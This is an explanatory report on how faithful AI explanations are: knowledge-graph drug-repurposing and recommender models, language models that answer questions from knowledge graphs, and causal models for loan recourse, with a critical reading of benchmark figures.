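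4. *Search.* After training, the program keeps the 25 likeliest first steps, the 5 likeliest continuations of each, and the single likeliest third step, which makes 125 paths. Where several paths reach the same product, it keeps the likeliest one. It then ranks the products by reward.

PGPR beat seven other recommenders at predicting Amazon purchases that the team had held back. For clothing, 7.0% of customers had at least one of their held-back purchases among PGPR's ten suggestions, compared with 4.6% for the next-best recommender. For CDs, the figures were nearly equal (16.9% and 16.8%). Xian and colleagues mention that ranking products directly by TransE, the embedding method from which they took their scoring function, did slightly better than PGPR. They accept PGPR's slightly worse results because the paths for TransE's recommendations would be post-hoc.

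Their claim that the paths "directly reflect how the decisions are generated" is only partly right. The score in the reward compares the customer's embedding, shifted by the embedding for "purchase", with the product's embedding. It doesn't depend on the path, so two different routes to the same conditioner earn the same reward. The final ranking uses this reward, so the path explains how the conditioner became a candidate but not why it ranked above a hairbrush, which depends on the embeddings. A neural network also chooses each step, and the path doesn't explain why the agent took one link rather than any of 249 others.

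The designer's choices also affect which paths customers see. *Graph Reasoning for Explainable Cold Start Recommendation* (2024) says PGPR's reward relies on a list of permitted path patterns, which takes time and expert knowledge to write and becomes impractical for long paths. Similar agents, such as MINERVA and PoLo, search biomedical graphs for links between drugs and diseases. *Comic*, a January 2026 paper on a rival method, criticizes these agents for needing extensive work on the reward.

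### Rules with a confidence

Rule learners drop the neural network altogether. The best known is AnyBURL, which Meilicke, Chekol and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion*, describe in full. It learns general rules from single paths in the graph. Suppose the graph records that a certain drug treats a certain disease. AnyBURL starts from that fact and takes a short random walk, which might go from the drug to a protein it binds and from there to the disease. Replacing the three names with variables turns the path into a rule:

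treats(X, Y) ← binds(X, A), linked to(A, Y)

In words, a drug X treats a disease Y if X binds some protein A that has a link to Y. AnyBURL then checks the rule against the known facts. Say the graph contains 100 pairs of a drug and a disease for which the right-hand side holds, and lists the drug as a treatment in 40 of them. The rule's confidence is

40 / 100 = 0.4.

Each drug-disease pair counts once, even if several paths connect the two, as when the drug binds three proteins linked to the disease. A smoothing step then corrects for rules that have been right in only a few cases.

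To make a prediction, AnyBURL finds the rules that apply to a new pair and uses the highest confidence among them as the score. If our rule, with a confidence of 0.4, applies along with two others at 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 0.4. The complete explanation is that the drug binds a particular protein, the protein has a link to the disease, and 40% of such pairs are known treatments. This explanation is faithful because the calculation contains nothing else. The drawback is that AnyBURL ignores agreement between rules, so three independent rules with a confidence of 0.4 give the same score as one.

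AnyBURL also learns narrower rules that mention particular entities. Meilicke and colleagues give the example of a general rule that people speak the official language of the country they live in, and a narrower one that people who live in France speak French. The narrower rule can have higher confidence, and it still works if the graph doesn't list France's official language.

Counting can also overstate a rule's confidence when two of its variables stand for the same thing. Take the rule that a drug treats a disease if it shares a protein target with a drug that treats the disease. If both drugs can be the same one, every known treatment confirms the rule, because a drug shares its targets with itself. The rule's confidence is then far too high for predicting new treatments. AnyBURL therefore requires different variables to stand for different things. On a graph of English word meanings,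 the team started with 2,004 rules that had a confidence of at least 0.5 and enough supporting cases, and only 215 remained after it enforced this requirement. Even so, the share of test questions with the right answer ranked first rose from 74% to 94%.

The confidence of such a rule can be misleading in drug discovery. The 60 pairs that count against our rule may include treatments nobody has tried, which are what researchers look for when repurposing drugs. The rule also doesn't distinguish a drug that corrects a protein's fault from one that makes it worse, since "binds" covers both. Although the rule looks like a mechanism, it describes only an association, which Pearl calls the level of seeing.

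Meilicke and colleagues compared AnyBURL with more than a dozen other methods, mostly based on embeddings, on five standard graphs with three measures each. It came first in 6 of the 15 comparisons, second in another 6, and third, fifth and ninth in the rest. Two of the graphs contain redundant facts that make simple rules unusually successful, but this is less true of the other three. AnyBURL also learned quickly. On a graph of about a million triples, it ranked the right answer in the top ten 68.6% of the time after 200 seconds of learning, and another 800 seconds added only 0.4 percentage points. At least on these tests in 2020, a readable method made predictions with little or no loss of accuracy.

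### TxGNN, a graph neural network with an explainer

Rules work poorly for diseases about which the graph contains few facts, because few paths reach them. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, by Huang, Chandak and colleagues, presents TxGNN, a model designed for these diseases. Its knowledge graph has about 8 million links among 123,527 nodes, including 17,080 diseases and 7,957 drugs. The graph lists no drug treatment for 92% of the diseases. TxGNN predicts a drug's indications (diseases it could treat) and contraindications (diseases whose patients should avoid it).

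The encoder is a graph neural network with separate weights for each type of relation, so a disease's genes and its symptoms contribute differently. In each round, it averages the neighbours' contributions under each relation and adds these averages to the node's own embedding. To score a drug for a disease, the model multiplies the two embeddings and a learned list of numbers for the "indication" relation entry by entry, adds up the products, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Training first covers every type of link in the graph, then only those between drugs and diseases.

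A disease with few links gets a poor embedding, so TxGNN supplements it from similar diseases. It counts the genes, symptoms, environmental exposures and related diseases that two diseases share as neighbours. If a rare disease shares six neighbours with disease A, three with B and one with C, their embeddings enter a weighted average with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The final embedding mixes this average with the disease's own, and the share of the average is

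c = 0.7 × exp(−0.7 × n) + 0.2,

where n is the number of relevant links the disease has. With no links, 90% comes from similar diseases. With one link, the share is 55%, and with five it is 22%.

Like other graph neural networks, TxGNN doesn't show which links mattered to its output, so Huang and colleagues added an explainer adapted from a method called GraphMask. For every message that travels along a link, a small network either keeps the message or replaces it with a fixed, learned substitute. This network is trained to block as many links as possible while changing TxGNN's predictions as little as possible. The program arranges the remaining links into paths. For a rare disorder of water balance, TxGNN ranked the drug amyl nitrite fifth, and the displayed path ran from the disorder through the gene *AVPR2*, congestive heart failure and the gene *NPR1* to the drug.

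Huang and colleagues call this approach "self-explanatory", but they also describe the explainer as "a post-training step", so it is post-hoc by the definitions used here. They checked it against the model by keeping only the links with an importance above 0.5, about 15% of the total, which reduced the model's test score only from 0.890 to 0.886. Keeping only the other 85% reduced it to 0.628. The selected links are therefore nearly sufficient for the model's performance across the whole test. This is much better evidence than a path that merely looks sensible, but it doesn't show that one displayed path accounts for one prediction. In the published equations, the explainer also masks only the messages inside the encoder, while the model adds information from similar diseases later, using a count of shared neighbours. For a disease without drugs, up to 90% of the embedding can come from that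 later step, so the path may not show which diseases contributed.

### What the TxGNN benchmark measured

The most quoted figures for TxGNN are improvements of 49.2% for indications and 35.1% for contraindications over eight other methods. These were four statistical measures of distance in networks, three graph neural networks and BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text. The paper measures performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. At any point in a ranked list, recall is the share of true treatments found so far, and precision is the share of candidates listed so far that are true treatments. The improvements are relative, so an increase from 0.50 to 0.75 would count as 50%. They don't mean that 49.2% more predictions were right.

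The two figures come from the paper's abstract, and the project page, *A Foundation Model for Clinician Centered Drug Repurposing* (2024), has the wording "up to 49.2% higher accuracy". The detailed results vary a great deal with the difficulty of the test:

| What the team removed from training | Gain over best rival, indications | Gain over best rival, contraindications |
|---|---|---|
| All drugs for randomly chosen diseases | 19.0% | 23.9% |
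| All drugs for a whole group of related diseases, and part of the biology (nine groups) | 0.5% to 59.3%, average 25.7% | 11.8% to 35.6%, average 18.7% |

When the tested diseases already had some known drugs, TxGNN had only a small advantage, scoring 0.913 for indications against 0.873 for the best competing method. Its advantage is therefore largest for diseases without treatments, as its designers intended, but even there its average gain is well below the headline figures.

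A high score on this test is also easier to get than it looks. In *CellAwareGNN*, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) say they follow TxGNN's evaluation method, which pairs each true drug with one randomly chosen wrong one. A real search runs through all 7,957 drugs. A model that ranks a true treatment above 99% of the others would score almost perfectly on the paired test, but about 80 drugs would still rank above that treatment in the full list. Huang and colleagues ran a small test closer to real use, based on ten drug approvals made after their data ended. TxGNN placed two of the ten drugs in its top 5%, or roughly the top 400. Huang and colleagues also found that hospital doctors had prescribed TxGNN's top suggestions for a disease more often than its low-ranked ones, which suggests that the rankings agree with medical practice, though not that the drugs work.

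### Rivals and successors

Zhang and colleagues kept TxGNN's architecture and changed the facts in its knowledge graph. With the original graph, the model scored 0.799 for indications on their test, which covered every disease linked to a drug. Updating the graph's sources to November 2025 raised the score to 0.816, and adding data on which genes are active in which immune cells raised it to 0.826, so more than half of the gain came from the update.

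In *Enhancing link prediction in biomedical knowledge graphs with BioPathNet*, Hu, Oleshko and colleagues (2026) argue for a different architecture, in which the model represents the connection between a drug and a disease rather than each separately. In simplified terms, BioPathNet multiplies the learned representations of the links along each path between the two nodes, then adds up the results for all paths. It does this step by step, without listing every path. On TxGNN's division of the data, BioPathNet scored higher than TxGNN for indications in all five disease groups tested, by 5.9 to 22.6 percentage points, but for contraindications in only two. For cancers and related diseases, its first 20 suggestions contained 62% of the known treatments, compared with 54% for TxGNN.

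In keeping with this view, BioPathNet computes its predictions along paths in a knowledge graph, and it is more accurate for indications than a model that doesn't. But each prediction draws on all the paths at once, and a doctor sees only ten, chosen by gradient as the paths for which a small change would most affect the score. For acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, its predictions included bosutinib, a drug for another leukaemia, and the main path displayed ran through the gene *BCR*. The steps in this path did enter the calculation, but the path was still selected post hoc from a sum too large to read.

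*Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks* (April 2026) restricts its explanations to simple paths in the hope that they will be clearer. In a manual check of the top ten suggestions for each of 15 diseases, 31.3% matched known associations and 51.3% had no support in the literature. Because the method is meant to find new treatments, the unsupported suggestions could include discoveries as well as mistakes. A readable path can help a researcher choose which suggestions to test, but it can't establish which are correct.

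Other teams now use TxGNN alongside other models. *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*, a February 2026 study of Alzheimer's disease, collected candidate drugs from TxGNN and two other models and used a language model to prioritize them. *Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization* (2026) introduces DrugKLM, which combines graph embeddings with a language model's reasoning about the disease. DrugKLM recovered more known treatments than TxGNN or either of its own parts alone. But it departs somewhat from the idea of computing predictions through the graph, because a language model's reasoning about a mechanism need not follow any link in the graph.

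## Language models that answer from a knowledge graph

DrugKLM is one of many recent systems that combine a knowledge graph with a large language model, a network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (Jelodar, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model holds its knowledge implicitly in its weights, which makes its facts hard to verify. In a combined system, the language model interprets the question, often guides the search, and writes the answer. The graph provides facts that a person can look up, cite and correct.

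Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, give the example of someone who asks for the home stadium of the team that won baseball's 1946 World Series. Answering takes two steps, from the series to the team and from the team to its stadium. In simplified form, the graph contains:

- (St. Louis Cardinals, championships, 1946 World Series)
- (St. Louis Cardinals, arena stadium, Busch Stadium)
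- (St. Louis Cardinals, arena stadium, Roger Dean Stadium)

The expected answer is Busch Stadium, since the Cardinals use Roger Dean Stadium only for spring training. Without a graph, ChatGPT correctly named the Cardinals but gave Sportsman's Park as their stadium. Luo and colleagues call this a hallucination (a made-up claim), but the Cardinals did play there in 1946. ChatGPT had answered a slightly different question from memory, and a reader had no source to check.

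Researchers usually test these systems on two sets of questions, WebQSP and CWQ. *RouterKGQA* (2026) describes WebQSP as 4,737 relatively simple questions and CWQ as 34,689 harder ones, which more often need several steps or carry extra conditions. Both use Freebase, a general knowledge graph with about 126 million triples. Scores are percentages of questions answered correctly. Small differences between papers' scores mean little, because some papers accept a correct answer anywhere in the output, while others check only the first answer. *RouterKGQA* also found two names in use for the same scoring calculation.

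### Facts in the prompt

The simplest way to connect a graph to a language model is to search the graph for triples related to the question and paste them into the prompt, the text the model receives. For the baseball question, a search by wording would easily find the triple about the 1946 World Series, but it could miss the one about Busch Stadium, which shares only the word "stadium" with the question.

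Jwa, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Less but Sufficient* that the facts ranked most relevant to a question may not be enough to answer it. They compared SubgraphRAG, which supplies up to 100 relevant facts, with their own method, which predicts the chain of relations needed to answer the question and supplies only the facts along it. On WebQSP, their method supplied about 15 facts per question. Seven language models with up to 32 billion weights gave exactly the right set of answers to 54% of questions with this shorter list and 44% with SubgraphRAG's. On CWQ, however, stronger models did better with the longer list, perhaps because they are better at ignoring irrelevant facts.

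GraphRAG is for people who have documents but no graph. Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024), in *From Local to Global*, describe how it builds a graph from text and answers from it:

1. Split the documents into passages of 600 tokens.
2. Have a language model list the entities and relationships in each passage, with a short description of each.
3. Merge entities that have the same name, and give a link more weight the more often the relationship turned up.
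4. Divide the graph into communities of closely linked entities, then keep dividing these into smaller ones until no further division is possible.
5. Have the language model summarise each community, from the smallest up.
6. For each question, have the model write partial answers from batches of summaries and rate their helpfulness from 0 to 100. Drop any rated 0 and combine the rest.

Given a collection of baseball articles, GraphRAG might put the Cardinals and their stadium in one community, and that community's summary could then contain the answer. But GraphRAG is mainly for broad questions that no single passage can answer, such as what the main themes of a collection are.

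Edge and colleagues tested GraphRAG on podcast transcripts and news articles, with 125 questions for each and a language model as the judge. Answers built from the whole collection were rated more comprehensive than answers from ordinary passage retrieval in 72% to 83% of comparisons, though ordinary retrieval gave more direct answers. The graph contributed little to this result. Against a version that ran the same answering step on the original text, without a graph, GraphRAG won only 57% of comparisons on the podcasts and 64% on the news, and the number of factual claims per answer did not differ significantly. The graph mainly saved money, since answering from the top-level summaries used over 97% fewer tokens than reading all the text.

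GraphRAG's answers are also hard to check. A language model builds the graph and then writes summaries of it, and either step can introduce errors. To check an answer, a reader has to trace it back through both. Later benchmarks have tested when graph retrieval works better than ordinary retrieval.

### Paths that the model plans or explores

In Reasoning on Graphs, the language model writes a plan before anything is retrieved. The method has three steps:

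1. *Plan.* The model writes three chains of relations that might lead to the answer. For the baseball question, one would be "championships, arena stadium".
2. *Retrieve.* A program finds every path in the graph that starts from an entity in the question and follows one of these chains.
3. *Answer.* The model reads the paths and writes an answer with an explanation.

Luo and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, to answer questions from a knowledge graph. They taught it to plan using the shortest paths in Freebase between the entities in a question and its known answers. The system scored 85.7% on WebQSP and 62.6% on CWQ, compared with 64.4% and 34.6% for Llama 2 without this training or the graph.

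They also tested the model with random paths. On WebQSP, the system's F1 score, which balances precision and recall, was 70.8 with planned paths, 49.7 with no paths and 35.2 with random ones. On CWQ, the scores were 56.2, 33.8 and 37.6. Planned paths therefore raised the score a great deal on both datasets, while random paths lowered it on WebQSP and raised it slightly on CWQ.

For the baseball question, the program retrieved one path to Busch Stadium and another to Roger Dean Stadium. The model answered Busch Stadium and quoted its path as the explanation. But the two paths differ only in the name at the end, so they contain no reason to prefer one stadium. Something missing from the explanation, such as the model's memory or the order of the paths, must have determined the answer.

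*Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses an existing language model, without further training, to explore the graph one link at a time. The program starts at the 1946 World Series, lists its relations, and has the model pick the three most promising. It follows those, then has the model pick the three best entities they lead to. If the model judges that the paths so far are enough, it answers. Otherwise the program runs another round, with at most three in total. A single question can take 22 calls to the model.

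Think-on-Graph raised GPT-4's score from 67.3% to 82.6% on WebQSP and, with the better of two variants, from 46.0% to 69.5% on CWQ. The visible paths can also help people correct the graph. When the system gave an outdated name for a team's spring training stadium, the path showed which triple needed changing.

However, some of Think-on-Graph's answers depend on facts that are not in the graph. One question was about the majority party in the country where Canberra is located. The graph had no "majority party" relation, but the program found a triple naming Anthony Albanese as Australia's prime minister, and the language model supplied his party from its training. If three rounds don't produce enough information, Think-on-Graph answers only from what the model learned in training. A user would need to know which parts of an answer came from the graph, because only those are supported by a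 triple.

### Paths limited to the graph

To write each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program uses these probabilities to choose one. *Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) changed this process so that the model can write only paths that exist in the graph.

The program first lists every path of up to two links from the entities in the question. It writes each path as a line of text, splits the line into tokens and stores all the lines in a prefix tree. In a prefix tree, lines that begin the same way share a branch until they differ. Part of the tree for the baseball question might look like this:

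- 1946 World Series → championships → St. Louis Cardinals
  - → arena stadium
    - → Busch Stadium
    - → Roger Dean Stadium
  - → championships → 2011 World Series

The probability of a path made of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on is then

P(path | question) = Π P(tᵢ | question, t₁…tᵢ₋₁) × C(tᵢ | t₁…tᵢ₋₁), multiplied over all tokens i.

The first factor is the model's ordinary probability for the next token. C is 1 if the tokens so far, including the new one, match the start of a line in the tree, and 0 otherwise.

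Suppose the model has written the path as far as "arena stadium" and gives "Sportsman" a probability of 0.6, "Busch" 0.3 and "Roger" 0.05. No line in the tree continues with "Sportsman", so C sets its probability to 0, and "Busch" becomes the most likely token. Programs usually work with logarithms of probabilities, so they set the value for a forbidden token to minus infinity, as *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes.

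When the path is complete, a special marker switches the constraint off, and the model writes a candidate answer. The program produces ten paths this way, each with a candidate answer. A second, more powerful model reads all the paths and candidate answers and writes the final answer, also without any constraint.

The team trained the first model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, to choose useful paths. The system scored 92.6% on WebQSP with ChatGPT as the second model and 75.8% on CWQ with GPT-4o-mini. Both scores were the highest in the team's comparison. A WebQSP question took two model calls and 3.6 seconds, compared with nearly 12 calls and 16 seconds for Think-on-Graph, which explores the graph link by link.

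Other methods apply the same constraint differently. Decoding on Graph alternates between free text and triples from the graph, and makes more triples available as the path grows. ReFactX (2025) uses one much larger prefix tree for all questions instead of a small tree for each.

### What the constraint guarantees

Luo and colleagues call a path faithful if it is in the graph, and by that definition all of their method's paths are faithful. But a faithful explanation usually means one that states what produced the model's output, and the constraint doesn't guarantee this. It ensures only that every triple in a finished path is in the graph and that the triples form a chain from an entity in the question. The triples may still be false if the graph contains errors.

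The path may also be irrelevant. The tree for the baseball question allows a path from the 1946 World Series through the Cardinals to the 2011 World Series, which doesn't help find a stadium. The model needs training to choose relevant paths. With the constraint applied in both cases, the same 8-billion-weight model led to a score of 28.3% on WebQSP without training and 92.7% with it. ChatGPT wrote the final answers in both cases. It scored at least 59.3% by itself, so the untrained model's valid but irrelevant paths seem to have made its answers worse.

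A path can even lead to the right answer without supporting it. When asked for the wife of the historian Niall Ferguson, the constrained model followed a path from Ferguson to one of his children and then to the child's other parent. The answer was correct, but two people can have a child without being married. Jwa and colleagues measured a similar problem in their own system. On WebQSP questions where the predicted chain of relations led to some answer, the chain matched the one annotators had recorded only 79.3% of the time.

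The constraint also doesn't ensure that the final answer comes from the path. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that it applies to the path but not to the candidate answers or the final one. When Luo and colleagues removed the constraint, accuracy on CWQ hardly changed, but only 48.1% of the correct answers came with a path that exists in the graph. In one example, the unconstrained model wrote that the American football player JaMarcus Russell was born in Tampa, then correctly answered that he was from Mobile, so the answer can't have followed from the path. With the constraint on, the path ended in Mobile and the answer stayed the same, so the model could evidently produce the answer without the corrected path.

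On average, the paths affect the answers. Accuracy on WebQSP fell when the team removed the constraint, and fell much further when the paths came from an untrained model. But a user can't tell from these averages whether a particular answer came from the path displayed with it.

Citations to documents have the same weakness. In Smith's *Interview with Yash Saxena* (2026), Saxena, who studies how AI systems use sources, says that citations added after an answer was written were more accurate in his team's human evaluation than citations written together with the answer. But a source found afterwards may have had no influence on the answer.

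A more reliable approach is to leave the language model out of the last step. Jwa and colleagues let a program follow the predicted chain and return whatever entity it finds at the end. The answer always comes from the path, though the path doesn't explain why the program predicted that chain. Since the prediction can be wrong, one version of the system answers only if the chain leads to exactly one entity. In a final test on new questions, this version answered only 18% of the WebQSP questions, with 90% of its answers right, and only 5% of the CWQ questions, with 96% right. It would decline the baseball question because the chain leads to two stadiums.

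### Whether newer models still gain from the graph

*Foresight-over-Graph* (Hong, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) reported some of the highest scores so far. Think-on-Graph can discard a link in the first round because the link's importance only becomes clear two links later. To address this, Foresight-over-Graph looks up to three links ahead, passes information about distant entities back towards the start, and then scores the nearby links again. In the baseball example, the link from the series to the Cardinals could score higher because it leads on to a stadium.

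With GPT-4o, the method's first answer was correct for 89.7% of WebQSP questions and 80.2% of CWQ questions, compared with 66.1% and 47.0% for GPT-4o alone. The scores are 91.6% and 87.0% if any correct answer in the output counts. WebQSP scores have therefore barely changed since graph-constrained reasoning reached 92.6% in 2024, while CWQ scores have risen by more than ten points.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may answer more of the questions correctly without a graph. In *Explore-over-Graph*, El Khatib and Difallah (2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which are recent though no longer the newest. They compared each model's unaided answers with those from Think-on-Graph and from their own method, XoG. They also repeated the tests after removing 40% of the facts needed to answer the questions.

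| Model and question set | No graph | Think-on-Graph | XoG | Think-on-Graph, 40% removed | XoG, 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, WebQSP | 76.4 | 80.3 | 85.7 | 71.8 | 83.5 |
| GPT-5.5, WebQSP | 79.1 | 86.2 | 87.3 | 78.6 | 83.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, WebQSP | 80.7 | 85.8 | 89.2 | 78.6 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4, CWQ | 55.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 56.1 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.5, CWQ | 74.0 | 78.0 | 80.5 | 74.1 | 75.9 |
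| Claude Opus 4.8, CWQ | 62.8 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 68.2 | 68.8 |

When the graph is complete, XoG still improves the newer models. On WebQSP, it adds 8 to 9 points to all three models. On CWQ, it adds 16.5 points to GPT-4 and 14.8 to Claude Opus 4.8, but only 6.5 to GPT-5.5, which scores much higher than the other two when none of them uses a graph.

These gains may understate the value of a graph for private or very recent facts. Both question sets are public and cover well-known people and places, so models may have seen many of the answers in training. *Reasoning by Exploration* (2025) drew a similar conclusion from GPT-4.1's good scores without a graph.

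When 40% of the needed facts were missing, GPT-5.5 scored about as well without the graph as it did with Think-on-Graph. XoG handled the missing facts better because it can fill gaps. When a link seems to be missing, it uses embeddings to propose likely entities, and the language model chooses among them. If the link from the Cardinals to Busch Stadium were missing, XoG could still find the right stadium. But its path would then include a guessed link, which a reader could not look up in the graph and which graph-constrained reasoning would have ruled out.

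## The view that an explanation needs a causal model of the world

A path through a knowledge graph can connect a person's income with a lender's decision, but it usually doesn't show how the decision would change if the person earned more. Some researchers think an explanation should answer such questions and therefore needs a causal model.

Karimi makes the most general case for this view. He observes that explainable AI has so many competing methods that researchers now write surveys of its surveys, and that some well-known methods fail basic checks. Many people blame the lack of a ground truth, a correct explanation to compare a method's output with. Karimi thinks the causal model of the system being explained is that ground truth.

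An example from an earlier paper of his runs through the rest of this section. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender whose model approves a loan if

income + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000.

Savings depend in turn on income:

savings = 0.3 × income + u,

where u is a personal term for everything else that affects a person's savings. One applicant has an income of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. Her score is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, so the model rejects her.

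Karimi sorts explanatory questions into six kinds and assigns each to one of Pearl's three levels. The loan questions in the table are this report's own illustrations.

| Kind of question | For the loan | Level |
|---|---|---|
| What explains the distribution of the data? | How do income and savings vary among applicants? | Seeing |
| What underlying factors generate the data? | What affects savings besides income? | Seeing |
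| How does the model turn inputs into outputs? | What happens to the score if we enter a higher income? | Doing |
| How do the model's internal mechanisms work? | What does each step of the calculation do? | Doing |
| Why did the model make this decision? | Why did it reject this applicant? | Imagining |
| Why would the decision differ with a different input? | Would it have approved her on a higher salary? | Imagining |

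He then states two theorems. The first is that the true structural causal model is sufficient to answer all six kinds of question if it has no causal loops and no unrecorded common causes. The second is that this model is also necessary, meaning that any model that differs from it in even one equation, or in the distribution of the unobserved influences, gives a wrong answer to at least one of the six.

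The causal view can also explain why existing methods fail. LIME, a popular method, varies the inputs around a case and fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs. Because it varies each input independently, it can test the model on combinations that never occur, and the explanation then reflects the model's arbitrary behaviour there. Karimi adds that explanations based on causes should hold up better when conditions change, since such changes typically alter only one mechanism.

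### What the theorems prove

Both theorems depend heavily on how Karimi sets up the problem. He defines an accurate and complete answer as one that agrees exactly with the true causal model, so the true model answers every question correctly by definition. For the second theorem, he also assumes that any two different models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. It follows directly that any model other than the true one gets at least one answer wrong. The examples in the proof illustrate this assumption but do not establish it for causal models in general.

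The assumption can fail. Suppose we rewrite the savings equation as 0.3 × income − w, where w is −u. This changes one equation but no prediction about income, savings or the loan, so we can't tell the two models apart by asking about those variables. Karimi limits the assumption to "the model class under consideration", which could exclude such duplicates.

The second theorem also concerns someone who wants exact answers to all six questions, but most people want an answer to only one. To work out what a pay rise would do for the applicant, we need the savings equation but not the distribution of u among other people.

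Some of the questions require no model of the world. In the proof, Karimi warns that a hidden common cause could mislead anyone who tries to learn from observational data how a model turns inputs into outputs. But a person with access to the lender's model can enter any income and savings and see the resulting score. This is an intervention on the model's inputs, and it works even if nobody knows how people save. Karimi partly acknowledges this when he describes tracing a network's internal calculations as exact causal discovery. A large network has billions of parts, though, and researchers would have to group them into larger units before a person could follow them.

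Karimi anticipates the objection that his argument is circular. He calls the true causal model a "normative ideal" and compares it to the best possible classifier, which researchers rarely have but always try to approach. He admits that requiring a causal model replaces the problem of explanation with the equally hard problem of discovering causes, but he prefers working on an explicit hard problem to producing more methods that nobody can properly evaluate. In practice he recommends partial causal models built from known relationships, and he accepts that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns or biases.

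The comparison with classifiers has a weakness. We can test two classifiers on new data to see which is closer to the ideal, but we can't always do this with causal models. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives an example in which a person needs a score of at least 1. The average score is 0 without a certain action and 1 with it, and luck raises or lowers each person's score by a random amount. In one causal model, luck has the same effect with or without the action. In the other, the action reverses it, so that someone who would have been 0.5 above average without the action is 0.5 below average with it. Because good and bad luck are equally common, both models predict identical records and identical results from any experiment, so neither kind of data can show which is right. Yet a person who scores 0.5 without the action would score 1.5 with it according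 to the first model and 0.5 according to the second, so the action would get her the score she needs only if the first model is right.

Karimi also presents the opposing view that structural causal models may not suit human explanation. People often reason with intuitive theories about objects, forces and properties such as mass and friction, which are richer than a list of variables joined by equations. They ask what would have happened if an object hadn't been there, or if a reasonable person had acted differently, and both questions are hard to express as setting a variable to a value. He suggests that models with several levels of description might help, but considers the matter open. If this view is right, an explanation could agree perfectly with the true equations and still not be something people would recognise as an explanation.

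### Advice for a rejected applicant

The causal view has its clearest practical use in recourse, which is advice on how to change an unfavourable decision. Ordinary counterfactual explanations treat each input as something the applicant can change separately, so our applicant, who is 25,000 points short, might hear that she needs an income of $100,000 or savings of $30,000.

Karimi and colleagues instead calculate what a pay rise would do, using Pearl's steps of abduction, action and prediction:

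1. *Abduction.* Find her personal term from her current figures: u = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. *Action.* Set her income to 85,000.
3. *Prediction.* Her savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000, and her score becomes 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which is just enough.

Each extra dollar of income adds 1 point directly and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 points through savings, for a total of 2.5 points. So she needs 25,000 / 2.5 = $10,000 more, not $25,000. If she raised her income to $100,000, her savings would reach $32,500 and her score 262,500, far above the threshold.

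Advice that ignores causes can also understate how much a person needs to change. In another of Plečko and colleagues' examples, a lender requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit, and an applicant's income exceeds her spending by 0.5. An extra 0.5 of income would be enough if her spending stayed the same. But if people spend 60% of any extra income, she needs 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 more, and if they spend all of it, no pay rise will help.

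Karimi and colleagues also tested their method on a German credit dataset, using causal equations they fitted by linear regression. For one 32-year-old man, the ordinary method recommended waiting six years, while the causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. The team measured how much each recommendation required an applicant's features to change, relative to each feature's range. For 50 rejected applicants, ordinary recommendations required 39% more change on average when the lender's model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. The team had already proved that causal recommendations cannot require more change than ordinary ones if the causal model is right, so the experiment shows only how large the difference would be if the fitted equations were true. No applicant tried the recommendations, and those based on a wrong causal graph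 could fail.

An intervention, as Pearl defines it, cuts a variable off from its usual causes, but some actions leave those causes in place. An applicant who borrows $5,000 from her family, for example, still saves part of her salary. Karimi and colleagues model such actions with an additive intervention, which adds an amount to savings without replacing the savings equation. They also distinguish features that can never change, such as race, from features like a credit score, which a person can't set directly but can change by earning or saving more.

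The loan calculation assumes that u will still be 2,500 when the applicant applies again. Plečko and colleagues consider this unrealistic. They describe a student who fails an exam, goes to the teaching assistants' office hours as advised, and retakes the exam. Her ability is the same, but she may have slept worse or be under more stress. Similarly, our applicant might have to pay for a car repair. With an income of $85,000, she qualifies only if u is at least 2,500. In Karimi and colleagues' simulated population, u has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2,500. If her new u were a fresh draw from that population, she would have about a 16% chance of approval at $85,000, compared with about 98% at $100,000. The cruder advice would then be much safer. Some of u probably persists, so her chance at $85,000 should be higher than 16%.

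Plečko and colleagues therefore look for the least demanding action that is likely enough to succeed. They also develop methods that learn from records of the same people before and after they act on advice. Unlike ordinary records or ordinary experiments, these records show how much of the personal term carries over.

Approval also doesn't mean the applicant has become more likely to repay. If she borrows $5,000 from her family and leaves it in her account, the model approves her, but she has an extra debt. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of change gaming, such as opening dummy credit card accounts to improve a credit score. In its framework, every action has one effect on the model's inputs and a separate effect on the true outcome. If many applicants game the model, its predictions get worse, the lender retrains it,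 and the old advice stops working.

Avasarala and colleagues look for a stable model, one that stays the same when the lender retrains it on people who followed its advice. They prove that repeated retraining approaches such a model if people's responses to the advice are weak enough. In tests on real and partly simulated credit data, accounting for causal effects reduced the incentive to manipulate features that don't affect repayment. The method requires more causal knowledge than the loan example contains, since the savings equation contains no information about who repays.

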